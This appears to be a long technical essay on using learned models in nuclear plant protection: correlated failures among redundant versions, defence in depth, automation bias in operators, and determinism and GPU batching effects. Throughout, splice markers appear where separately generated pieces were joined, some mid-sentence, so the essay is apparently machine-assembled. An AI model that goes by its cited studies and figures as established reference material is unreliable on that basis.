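Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard demand and no chance of failing on the rest. One version fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 demands. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent.

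With four such versions in the two-out-of-four trip, three or more must fail to lose the function:

0.01 × (4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴) = 0.000037

That is about 1 in 27,000. Four copies of one version fail once in 1,000 demands, so four different versions fail about 27 times less often, but still more than 9,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The model assumes that the versions are a random sample, which is doubtful for programming teams but fairly close to what happens in training. A developer who trains the same network four times from different random starting points draws four versions from one distribution. The data and the task determine which inputs are hard, and both are the same in every run.

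### Twenty-seven programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

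Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates predict about 126 such inputs if failures are independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The result lay about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

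In one pair, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programmers made this geometry mistake independently, and the researchers did not think the specification was to blame.

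Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the development process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version study, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

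In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than those published from the Los Angeles experiments. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Finally, they cited a NASA-led study of 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, which had also found dependent failures.

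These replies are good on the narrow question of independence, but they do not show how strongly failures would be correlated in programs for other tasks, and the 1986 paper limits its conclusion to the one application. Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. The average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about 0.000001. The NASA study found a similar gain, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

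Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the claim that a particular set of versions fails independently at the very high reliabilities where people most want to claim it, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program because language models have made each version cheap to produce. If one language model writes all the versions, its tendencies may lead to shared mistakes, like those the students made in geometry.

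### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

The large measurements of correlated errors available are for language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models with the same architecture or developer had more closely correlated errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when both differed.

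Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity between models that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

These results count against using one language model to check another's calibration figures. Their implications for a small model in a pressure channel are less clear. General language models are trained on much of the same public text, while a pressure estimator might have five inputs and be trained only on one plant's records. Such estimators would not share errors from public text, but they may share more errors from plant data. Four estimators for the same plant would probably all be trained on the same few years of records, which contain no serious accidents. Developers could add simulated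 accidents, but if these all come from one simulation code, an error in that code will affect every model.

The 60 per cent figure also cannot serve as a beta factor. It measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, but a protection system's reliability depends on how often both are wrong at the same time. For a trip signal, the agreement rate would always be 100 per cent, because two channels that wrongly fail to trip give the same output.

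A developer can directly measure how often candidate models fail together by running them on the same test cases and counting joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did. This takes little computation for small models. However, the count is only as reliable as the test cases, and if they come from the same simulator as the training data, they will not reveal the simulator's errors.

### Changing the model, changing the data

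Al Rashdan and colleagues trace the problem in vision models mainly to reuse. Developers often draw on the same public image collections, and it isn't always possible to tell how much two collections overlap. They also reuse feature extractors, the layers that detect edges, shapes and other features in an image before later layers produce a decision. In transfer learning, a developer adapts an existing model to a new problem, so two teams that start from the same public model may inherit the same weaknesses even if they work independently. Even models built separately tend to use the same type of convolutional network.

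The study suggests several remedies, some for redundant systems and some for checking a model with independent data. Each changes something different:

| Remedy | What changes | What both models can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote between different architectures | The structure of the network | Anything that is missing or mislabelled in shared data |
| Train on different datasets | The examples | Cases that both collections lack |
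| Generate new images with a second network | The individual images | Cases that the generator never saw |
| Rotate or alter existing images | The presentation | The same gaps and wrong labels as before |
| Use PyTorch for one model and TensorFlow for another | The software library | The data, the labels and the architecture |
| Add a thermal camera | The physical signal | Fires that neither camera can see |

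Voting between architectures trained on different datasets is the most promising remedy that keeps the same signal, but two datasets can share a bias even if they have no images in common. The study gives the example of a model that learns to treat firefighters as a sign of fire because they often appear in its training images. A second dataset may well have the same bias, since news photographers tend to arrive after the fire brigade. Both models might then be slow to recognise a fire in an electrical cabinet with nobody nearby, which is the kind of fire a fire watch is meant to detect.

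Generated images have a similar weakness. Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest that a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic new images, could create datasets that are guaranteed to be unique. That would rule out duplicates, but the network learns from existing images and would probably reproduce their gaps.

PyTorch and TensorFlow are software libraries for building and training neural networks. The study proposes using both to validate a model, not to make redundant channels diverse. This is reasonable for validation, because if the same network gives different answers in the two libraries, one of them may have a bug. Using both also helps a little with the NRC's rule against shared engineering tools. But if a designer used the two libraries to justify calling two channels diverse, both channels would still have learned the same thing from the same examples. Similarly,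 for ordinary software, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

### Measuring something else

A thermal camera detects heat, so fires that are hard for it to detect need not be hard for a visible-light camera. Suppose 1 per cent of fires start in poor light, where a visible-light model misses one in ten, and a different 1 per cent start beside hot pipes, where a thermal system misses one in ten. If each system detects all other fires, it misses 1 fire in 1,000 overall. By the Eckhardt–Lee calculation, two separately trained visible-light models would both miss 1 fire in 10,000. A visible-light model and a thermal system would never miss the same fire, because no fire is hard for both to detect.

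Real cameras will perform worse than this. If scaffolding blocks both views in 1 in 1,000 fires, the pair will miss those fires however good the models are, so the cameras should be in different places. According to the study, electromagnetic interference could also upset several portable units at once. If both cameras feed networks that start from the same public feature extractor, the networks will again share some errors. Using a plain temperature threshold on the thermal camera instead of a network avoids this, and reviewers can understand it in minutes.

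The water level in the steam generators, where hot coolant boils water for the turbine, could serve as a diverse signal for the pressure trip. When a plant loses feedwater, that level falls and the coolant pressure rises, so a trip on low level can back up a trip on high pressure. Designers already use such pairs, and they work just as well when one trip contains a learned model, provided the model does not use the other trip's signal. If the network estimates pressure partly from the steam generator level, one set of faulty level readings can defeat both trips.

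Human action can also count as diverse, as when an operator reads a gauge after the camera that normally reads it stops producing an image. But if the camera system shows a wrong but plausible number, the operator has no reason to step in.

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI as a whole. It proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode instead of making the usual assumption of independence. The paper develops the idea only briefly and gives no failure rates. Its most useful part is a list of dataset and model attributes that affect several functions, such as whether the data include rare events. A deficiency in one of these attributes can affect prediction, detection and monitoring together.

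Networks trained on the same data can fail together even when they are not redundant channels. A plant might use one network to estimate pressure and another, perhaps from a different supplier, to monitor the transmitters for drift. If both learned from the same records of normal operation, the drift monitor may be least reliable in the conditions where the pressure estimate is wrong.

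## Defence in depth and the place of a learned component

A drift monitor that checks a pressure estimator's transmitters provides defence in depth, because it is a second layer of protection in case the measurement goes wrong. The estimator and the monitor do different jobs, so they are not redundant channels.

### Layers, copies and alternatives

The usual scheme for a whole plant has five levels. Careful design and operation prevent disturbances, and control systems correct those that still happen. Safety systems handle the accidents the designers planned for. Extra equipment and procedures limit an accident that goes beyond the design, and emergency plans protect people off the site if radioactive material escapes.

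Within the instrumentation, US reviewers usually count four layers, which the NRC calls echelons of defence. In the pressure example they are:

- normal control, which keeps the pressure near 15.5 megapascals with heaters that raise it and cold sprays that lower it
- reactor trip, which drops the control rods when the pressure passes 16.5
- actuation of engineered safety features, such as the pumps that inject water into a leaking system and the valves that seal the containment building
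- monitoring and operator action, meaning the displays, alarms and manual controls with which people can do what the automatic layers fail to do

Redundancy and diversity can both make a single layer more reliable, while defence in depth addresses the failure of a whole layer. A plant can have several layers without diversity between them. If the control and trip systems run the same software on the same processors, one fault may disable both layers.

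If normal control lets the pressure reach the setpoint once in 10 years, and the trip fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, the pressure goes past the setpoint without a trip once in 100,000 years on average. This multiplication is valid only if whatever upset the control layer does not also affect the trip layer.

### What a wrong output does in each layer

| Layer | Possible learned component | Effect of a wrong output | What is left |
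|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | A network that sets the heaters and sprays | The pressure leaves its normal range | All the other layers |
| Reactor trip | A network that estimates pressure in every channel | No trip on high pressure | Trips on other signals, safety features, operators |
| Engineered safety features | A network that recognises a leak and starts the pumps | The pumps do not start, or start for no reason | Operators |
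| Monitoring | A network that filters alarms | Operators miss the event or misread it | The automatic layers, if they still work |

The control layer seems to be the best place for a learned component because it has the most protection behind it. But it is also the only layer that acts continuously, so its errors start events rather than fail to stop them. General Design Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity control systems, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods.

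A conventional controller usually has one job, and its worst malfunction is easy to describe. A network that moves the rods, sets the feedwater flow and adjusts the turbine valves could get all three wrong at once, and the plant's accident analysis may not cover that combination. NRC reviewers already look for this problem in ordinary digital systems, where a malfunction in one platform might trigger several functions at once.

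Engineered safety features can do harm by starting when they are not needed. The NRC treats such a spurious operation as an event in its own right, and according to its guidance, a partial start can be worse than none. If one division of emergency cooling starts by mistake and the displays show a complete start, operators may need longer to work out what is wrong than if nothing had started. A neural network that issues start commands and also summarises plant status could produce both the mistaken start and the false display.

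In the monitoring layer, a wrong output has no effect until a person acts on it or fails to act. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) suggests alarm filtering as a possible use, since process plants have struggled with floods of alarms for decades. Operators often read alarms as a pattern, so a filter that hides the wrong alarm changes the pattern they see. Most of its filtering would also happen during disturbances, when the data look least like normal operation.

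### The four-region chart

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The paper sorts uses of AI into regions by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the AI acts. The examples for regions 3 and 4 come from the paper.

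| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: aids to the design or maintenance of safety systems | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region 1: a tool that suggests how to sort maintenance tickets | Region 2: a robot that inspects an office roof |

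Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether there is time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region 3 there is, so the regulators want a robust process for checking it. In region 4 a check may be possible in principle but too slow to be useful, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to deal with its failures.

The assistant that looks up a calibration tolerance belongs in region 3, and a network inside a trip channel belongs in region 4. The chart is only a way to think about risk and does not quantify it. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

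A tool can also move to a different region without any change to its software. In Bye's example, engineers in an office use a language model to search past operating events, which raises few regulatory concerns. If the plant connects the same model to a system that advises the control room, the model becomes part of what Bye calls the control loop, the functions that directly influence the plant in real time.

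### A learned controller inside conventional limits

The usual proposal for region 4 is to let a learned controller optimise the plant while simple conventional equipment enforces the limits. The Simplex architecture in software engineering is a version of this, in which a decision module hands control to a verified fallback whenever the system nears the edge of its safe range. Bye describes a learned controller in the chemical industry that controlled the level in a tank where a classic controller could not be used. For a nuclear plant, Bye would limit such a controller to a few inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and back it up with traditional safety systems, so that the safety claim can rest on those systems.

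The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly write that nobody can yet quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that its integrity may therefore have to come from the architecture around it.

This is a good argument, but the protection can be credited (counted on in the safety analysis) only if it covers every unsafe output, acts in time, and shares no inputs or assumptions with the model.

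It is hard to protect against every way a controller can cause damage. A high-pressure trip does not protect against a controller that leaves the sprays on and lowers the pressure, so the plant also needs a low-pressure trip. Neither trip responds if the controller switches the sprays on and off every few seconds, which keeps the pressure steady while repeated cooling cracks the hot metal around the nozzles. Limiting the controller's outputs helps, but a permitted output that is safe for a minute can become unsafe if it continues for an hour. For example, full heater power is appropriate after a dip in pressure, but not once the pressure has recovered.

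Timing comes down to a short calculation. Say the pressure must stay below 17.2 megapascals and the trip takes two seconds to become effective after the pressure passes 16.5. The fastest rise that the trip can handle is

(17.2 − 16.5) / 2 = 0.35 megapascals per second

Heaters warm the water slowly, so a controller that controls only heaters and sprays would pass easily. One that can also shut the turbine's steam valves can raise the pressure much faster. The designer has to use the fastest pressure rise the hardware allows, not the fastest in the training data, because a faulty network may do things it never did in training.

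Shared inputs can defeat an otherwise sound design. Suppose the controller takes its pressure reading from channel A's transmitter, which drifts 1.2 megapascals low. The controller turns up the heaters to hold A's reading at 15.5 megapascals, which pushes the true pressure towards 16.7. Channel A will not vote to trip, but channels B, C and D will when the pressure passes 16.5. The plant survives this fault and would still survive it if one more channel failed.

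Suppose one neural network supplies the pressure estimate to both the controller and all four protection channels. If the estimate is 1.2 megapascals too low, the true pressure settles at 16.7 megapascals while every channel reads 15.5, so the reactor does not trip. General Design Criterion 24 limits the connections between control and protection to guard against this kind of shared failure.

Shared assumptions are harder to find. If engineers train the controller on a simulator and use the same simulator to choose the trip setpoints, a flaw in the simulator's physics can cause both control errors and incorrect setpoints.

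The controller's quality still matters even when the protection meets all three conditions. If the learned controller pushes the pressure to the setpoint once a year instead of once in 10 years, the missed trips in the earlier calculation become ten times as frequent, occurring once in 10,000 years. A controller rewarded for output may also learn to run close to the limit. Holding the pressure at 16.2 megapascals instead of 15.5 would cut the margin to the trip from 1.0 to 0.3, and ordinary disturbances would start to trip the reactor.

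### GURU: what exists and what is planned

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this arrangement. GURU is a system of cooperating AI agents from the company MSBAI. One planned use is to control a very small reactor, of about 100 kilowatts, with no crew on site. Proposed US licensing rules anticipate this kind of operation. The reactor's power depends on the position of rotating drums around the core, which reflect neutrons on one side and absorb them on the other.

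In the design, a learned layer proposes and ranks drum movements but has no safety authority. A second layer compares the learned model's predicted state with the reactor's live state and demotes the proposal if the gap is too large. A third layer runs about 100 variations of the proposed movement through a simplified physics model with known error bounds. If a movement would break a limit on reactivity or fuel temperature, this layer vetoes it, however highly the learned layer ranked it. Outside the safe range, a conventional protective system takes over and alerts a human supervisor.

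Most of this does not exist yet. The company has checked its neutron simulations against published benchmarks and matched the measured multiplication factor of a Chinese test reactor to within 0.0006. It also has a simulated controller that follows power targets using simplified physics, and a detector that responded when researchers injected disturbances into recorded or simulated reactor data. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the veto, which the safety case depends on, as a research target.

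Their results from other fields support the general idea. In aerodynamic simulation, a learned model assigned 0.90 confidence to a set-up that then failed, and the conventional solver exposed the error. A limit that exists only in the training objective is not a layer of defence. In a simulation of aircraft teams, the training objective penalised insufficient separation between aircraft, but separation was not a hard limit. One round of further training raised mission success from 56 to 70 per cent of runs, but also raised the share of runs with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

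The veto may also be less independent than it looks, because the plan is to use the same campaign of detailed simulations to train the learned models and to establish the simplified physics model. An error in those simulations could then make both rate a bad movement as good. Both also start from the live state of the reactor, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The simplified model helps because physical laws constrain it in a way they do not constrain a network, but the conventional fallback still needs its own sensors and separately justified setpoints.

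### How a model outside the safety system wears layers down

A model with no connection to any safety system can still increase the demands on every layer of defence. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends dropping some tasks. With less maintenance, the turbine has more spurious trips. These lead to reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the protection system.

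If turbine trips that require a reactor trip rise from one every two years to three every two years, and the protection system still fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, missed reactor trips go from one in 20,000 years to one in about 6,700. The risk triples with no change to the protection system. The model may still look like a success, because the savings appear in the first year's budget while the extra trips occur one at a time. The three regulators use the example to show that a system with no direct effect on safety can still raise the risk in a way that existing engineering practice may not highlight. A plant can catch this by counting turbine trips before and after it adopts the model, and by agreeing in advance how many trips would make it return to the old schedule.

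Maintenance also affects whether redundant equipment fails together. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, simulated 40 years of wear on one pipe coupling in each of two emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment when the grid fails. The chance of an imperfect repair contributed more to the uncertainty about the two failing together than any physical property of the metal did. The study covers a single small part, but a model that recommends when and how to repair both generators affects that same factor.

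Bad repairs can cause latent failures, which stay hidden until the plant needs the equipment. According to Bye, many analysts are discussing whether such failures will become more dominant, and one possible reason is the use of AI in design, if the assumptions behind it prove false. Work away from the control room leaves more time for checking, though.

That advantage shrinks when everyone takes advice from one family of models. A design engineer might ask an assistant for a pressure transmitter's accuracy and use the answer to choose the setpoint. A technician might ask for the calibration tolerance, and an operator might ask how far the four readings may drift apart before someone must act. If the assistant confuses the transmitter with a similar one each time, the three answers agree and seem to confirm one another.

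Three independent checks that each miss 1 error in 20 would together miss 1 in 8,000. If all three rely on the same mistaken retrieval, they will miss the resulting error every time. Using different models would give only limited protection, because language models tend to make the same errors. Having at least one of the three checkers open the manufacturer's data sheet is more effective. The regulators raise a wider version of the problem, in which one AI system used at several reactor sites fails at all of them from a common cause.

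### Operators as a layer

Many proposals for advisory tools rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The NRC allows an applicant to credit a manual action against a common cause failure if a human factors evaluation shows the action is feasible and reliable in the time available. The operator's displays and controls must be unlikely to fail from the same cause, and the controls should connect downstream of the equipment that may have failed.

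If the networks in all four channels read pressure too low, the operator needs a pressure gauge that does not depend on them and a trip switch wired in after the voting logic. A safety analysis might credit this manual action if the operator had ten minutes to act, but would not if there were only ten seconds.

Those conditions concern equipment and time. Whether people actually notice when a model is wrong is a separate matter, and most of the evidence is from outside the nuclear industry. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated outputs and discount contrary information automation bias. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, collects the measurements:

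- In controlled medical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.
- In a study across 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3.
- When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better.
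- In cockpit simulators, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine on a false automated alert did so anyway.
- Teams did no better than individuals at spotting problems that the automation had failed to flag.

The last result matters for control rooms, where several people look at the same displays. The medical figures also show that a tool that is usually right can improve decisions overall and still make the people checking it less likely to catch its errors. Average performance is therefore a poor guide, because a layer of defence has to work when the tool is wrong.

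A more accurate model can leave the combined error rate unchanged if operators come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and operators catch nine errors in ten, so that errors go uncaught 0.1 per cent of the time. If a new version is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time but operators catch only half its errors, the rate of uncaught errors is still 0.1 per cent.

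Effort seems to be part of the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies without automation bias, against nine with it. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, whereas many of the studies with strong effects paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in. Licensed operators resemble the experts much more than the online workers. In contrast to the medical result on explanations, the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that people correctly rejected more of the automation's wrong proposals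 when it showed more of its workings.

Earlier research, mostly on simpler tasks, had suggested that more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse at handling its failures. In the most relevant test for nuclear plants, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning gave expert operators realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find this trade-off. Their result is a good reason not to apply laboratory figures directly to control rooms. However, they varied the degree of automation and did not test the effect of working for years beside a learned model that is nearly always right.

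Bye worries that operators' skills may fade in those years as their job shifts from acting to monitoring, and that a generation that has only ever monitored may be unable to step in. According to Stein, aviation training that includes deliberate automation failures reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Bye suggests the "wild idea" of an assistant that mixes good and bad advice at random, so that operators have to stay alert. That might suit a training simulator, but a regulator would probably not accept its use during an accident.

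Plant risk models do not yet account for any of this. Bui and colleagues point out that existing methods for estimating human error do not include trust in AI or AI transparency as factors, and they have designed simulator experiments to measure both. Until results are available, an analyst who needs the probability that an operator will catch a learned model's mistake has to use a figure from medicine, aviation or older automation.

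## Determinism and repeatability

When NRC reviewers assess a digital protection system, they also ask whether its behaviour is deterministic. People who write about learned models use that word for at least four properties:

- repeatability: the same input gives the same output
- bounded response time: the output arrives within a known limit
- stability: nearby inputs give nearby outputs
- retraining consistency: training again on the same data gives an equivalent model

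None of these means that the output is right. A channel that always reports 15.5 megapascals has all four.

### What the criteria ask for

The NRC's *DI&C-ISG-06*, a guide for reviewing digital licence amendments, has two criteria for determinism and repeatability. Input signals must lead to output signals through known relationships, and the same inputs in the same sequence must give the same outputs within defined time limits. The NRC's safety evaluation of the NuScale small reactor design uses the same definition. Another NRC guide defines "deterministic" more narrowly, by timing alone. A computer or communications system meets that definition if its delay between stimulus and response has a guaranteed maximum and minimum, even if its outputs are random.

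A model with memory, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one, is repeatable if the same sequence of inputs from the same starting state always gives the same output. This applies to a recurrent network just as it does to an ordinary filter that averages the last ten readings.

Neither the guide nor the evaluation explicitly requires stability, and a conventional trip doesn't have it, since the comparator gives no trip signal at 16.499 megapascals and a trip signal at 16.501. Accuracy requirements impose it indirectly. Under *DI&C-ISG-06*, applicants should state how accurate each function is and the range of conditions in which it must work. If a model's estimate must be within 0.1 megapascals of the true pressure everywhere in that range, the estimates for two plant states whose true pressures differ by 0.01 megapascals can differ by at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21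 megapascals.

Under design control, Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to show that a model gives consistent results after retraining on identical images, but they add that how to achieve this is still a research topic. This recommendation goes further than the repeatability criterion. Two programming teams with the same specification will write different programs, and a regulator assesses the program that the plant will install. Similarly, a plant with a frozen model installs one particular set of parameters. Whether training would produce the same set again starts to matter when the plant retrains the model and its operators want to rely on evidence from the old one.

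| Property | Do the criteria ask for it? | Does a frozen network have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Yes | Yes, if the arithmetic always runs in the same order |
| Bounded response time | Yes | Yes on a simple processor, but hard to show on a graphics processor |
| Stability | Indirectly, through accuracy | Not necessarily |
| Retraining consistency | Only if the plant retrains | Often not |

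### The claim that vision models are inherently non-deterministic

A frozen feed-forward network gives the same output for the same input, because it passes each input through a fixed series of sums and simple non-linear steps, none of which uses random numbers. Al Rashdan and colleagues write that the high-level reasoning of a vision model "makes the system inherently non-deterministic", but as a claim about repeatability, this is false for such a network. A footnote in the same study defines a machine learning model as a mathematical function relating input to output, and a function has exactly one output for each input.

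Engineers sometimes choose designs that give different answers to the same input. Some developers keep dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, running in service because the spread of the answers gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Online learning also changes the answer to a repeated input. A designer who needs repeatability can leave out both.

The study's explanation suggests that Al Rashdan and colleagues were worried about unstable outputs rather than unrepeatable ones. They argue that what counts as the "same" input could be subjective because plant conditions vary so much. Two photographs of a gauge taken a second apart differ in thousands of pixels even if the needle has not moved. A network that reads 15.5 from one and 15.1 from the other every time it is shown them is repeatable but unstable. The researchers also point out that vision models often apply a threshold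 to a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight change in the light that lowers the probability of fire from 0.501 to 0.499 cancels the alarm.

A pressure estimator can be unstable too. Take the estimate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, without the constant b, and suppose that both measurements, once converted to megapascals, equal the coolant pressure in normal operation. Weights of 10 and −9 then fit the records perfectly, since 10 × 15.5 − 9 × 15.5 = 15.5. But if noise pushes x₁ up by 0.02 and x₂ down by 0.02, the estimate becomes

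10 × 15.52 − 9 × 15.48 = 15.88

so noise of 0.02 has caused an error of 0.38. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the same records, and the noise would cancel. Developers can steer training towards the second solution by penalising large weights or by adding noise to the training examples. Showing that they have succeeded near every input, and not only near the ones they tried, is a problem for verification.

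The other reason given is that learning is stochastic, so two training runs by the same person on the same machine give different results. This is true in ordinary practice, but it concerns the consistency of retraining and does not affect how the finished model behaves.

### How a fixed function can give two answers

Real non-determinism can still enter when a computer runs the model. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, about 16 significant digits in the common double-precision format, so 10²⁰ + 1 rounds to 10²⁰. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

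(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a less extreme case. The company added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all close to zero.

A small program on one processor always adds numbers in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for large networks, splits a long sum among many cores and then combines the partial sums. Thinking Machines argues that varying outputs from language models in service are mostly not caused by cores finishing in an unpredictable order, although that is a common explanation. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

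They found that batching is the main cause. A server handles several users' requests together, and its software picks a fast way to split the sums for that number of requests. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the order of addition, which affects the answer. The same thing happens on ordinary processors. In a plant, a server that reads gauges for many cameras might get 15.100000 from a photograph processed alone and 15.100001 from the same photograph processed with 30 others.

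For a stable model, a difference that small hardly affects safety. If rounding shifts a pressure estimate by 0.00001 megapascals while the pressure rises by 0.1 megapascals per second, the trip comes a ten-thousandth of a second early or late. The difference mainly complicates testing, because an engineer can no longer require today's outputs to match the recorded ones exactly and has to justify a tolerance instead.

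Language models magnify the difference because they generate text one token (roughly a word) at a time and feed each token back in, so one changed token can change everything after it. For this reason, most of the work on removing non-determinism concerns language models.

One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines used them to get identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a language model with 235 billion parameters. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they reduce throughput by 61.5 per cent, or by about 34 per cent after developers of the open-source server SGLang improved the method. The first figure seems to be the increase in running time. In a speed test on a much smaller model, reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job went from 26 seconds to 42, which is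 61.5 per cent longer but only a 38 per cent drop in throughput.

Later papers report larger losses. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop in throughput of up to 52 per cent for SGLang's deterministic mode. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop of up to 74 per cent with batch-invariant kernels in another server. For a batch of 32 requests, the time to generate one more token for each rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *CoRun*'s alternative fills every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so that the fast routines always split the sums in the same way. With this method, the step took 32.6 milliseconds. The method suits busy servers, but with a single request and more than 64 slots to fill, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

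*LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the server generates text quickly, checks it with a fixed-order computation and rolls the text back if the two disagree. According to the paper, deterministic inference is used mainly for debugging and verification.

These guarantees hold only for a fixed set-up. The guarantee in *CoRun* does not extend to other hardware, kernel versions or number formats. *DiFR* (2025) similarly limits exact checking to cases where the model, software and device stay the same. Replacing a plant's obsolete processor is therefore likely to cause small differences in output, even if the model has not changed.

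A pressure channel can avoid nearly all of this overhead because its network processes one set of readings at a time, on one processor, in an order set by the program. The gauge server could process photographs one at a time or in batches of constant size, and would probably be fast enough either way.

### Text that is random on purpose

Language-model assistants usually add randomness deliberately. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even at zero, the outputs of hosted models still vary. According to Zhao and colleagues, other researchers have found gaps of up to 70 per cent between the best and worst task scores from repeated runs that should have been identical.

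Repeatability has limited use in an assistant that looks up calibration tolerances. It lets an investigator reproduce a wrong answer months later, provided the plant has kept the exact question, documents and software. But it doesn't guarantee the same answer when a technician rephrases the question. Repeatability can even hide a mistake. If four technicians ask the same question and get the same wrong tolerance, it will go into all their work orders, whereas different answers would probably lead someone to check the data sheet.

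### Bounding the response time

A small frozen network does well on response time, often better than conventional software. Take one with five inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output. It needs

5 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 1 = 1,216

multiplications, whatever the input. Allowing a generous 100 clock cycles for each, a processor running at 100 million cycles per second finishes in about 1.2 milliseconds. By contrast, a program that repeats a calculation until the answer settles may take much longer on some inputs than on others.

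A simple protection processor has no general-purpose operating system. It runs one program in a loop that reads the inputs, does the calculations, compares the results with the setpoint and runs self-tests. Engineers calculate the maximum cycle time by adding up the longest possible time for each step. A watchdog timer starts with each cycle and signals an error if the cycle overruns.

The NuScale evaluation shows how a safety case uses deterministic timing. The protection logic runs on field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips with circuits that engineers configure for a particular job. NRC staff confirmed that the system completes its trip and safety-feature functions within 1 second, while the plant's safety analysis assumes delays of 2 to 150 seconds. The designers calculated the cycle time from worst-case conditions, and a missed cycle raises an alarm.

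A slow model reduces margin. The two-second trip in the earlier example could handle a pressure rise of up to 0.35 megapascals per second. If a model adds half a second to the trip time, the limit falls to 0.7 / 2.5 = 0.28 megapascals per second.

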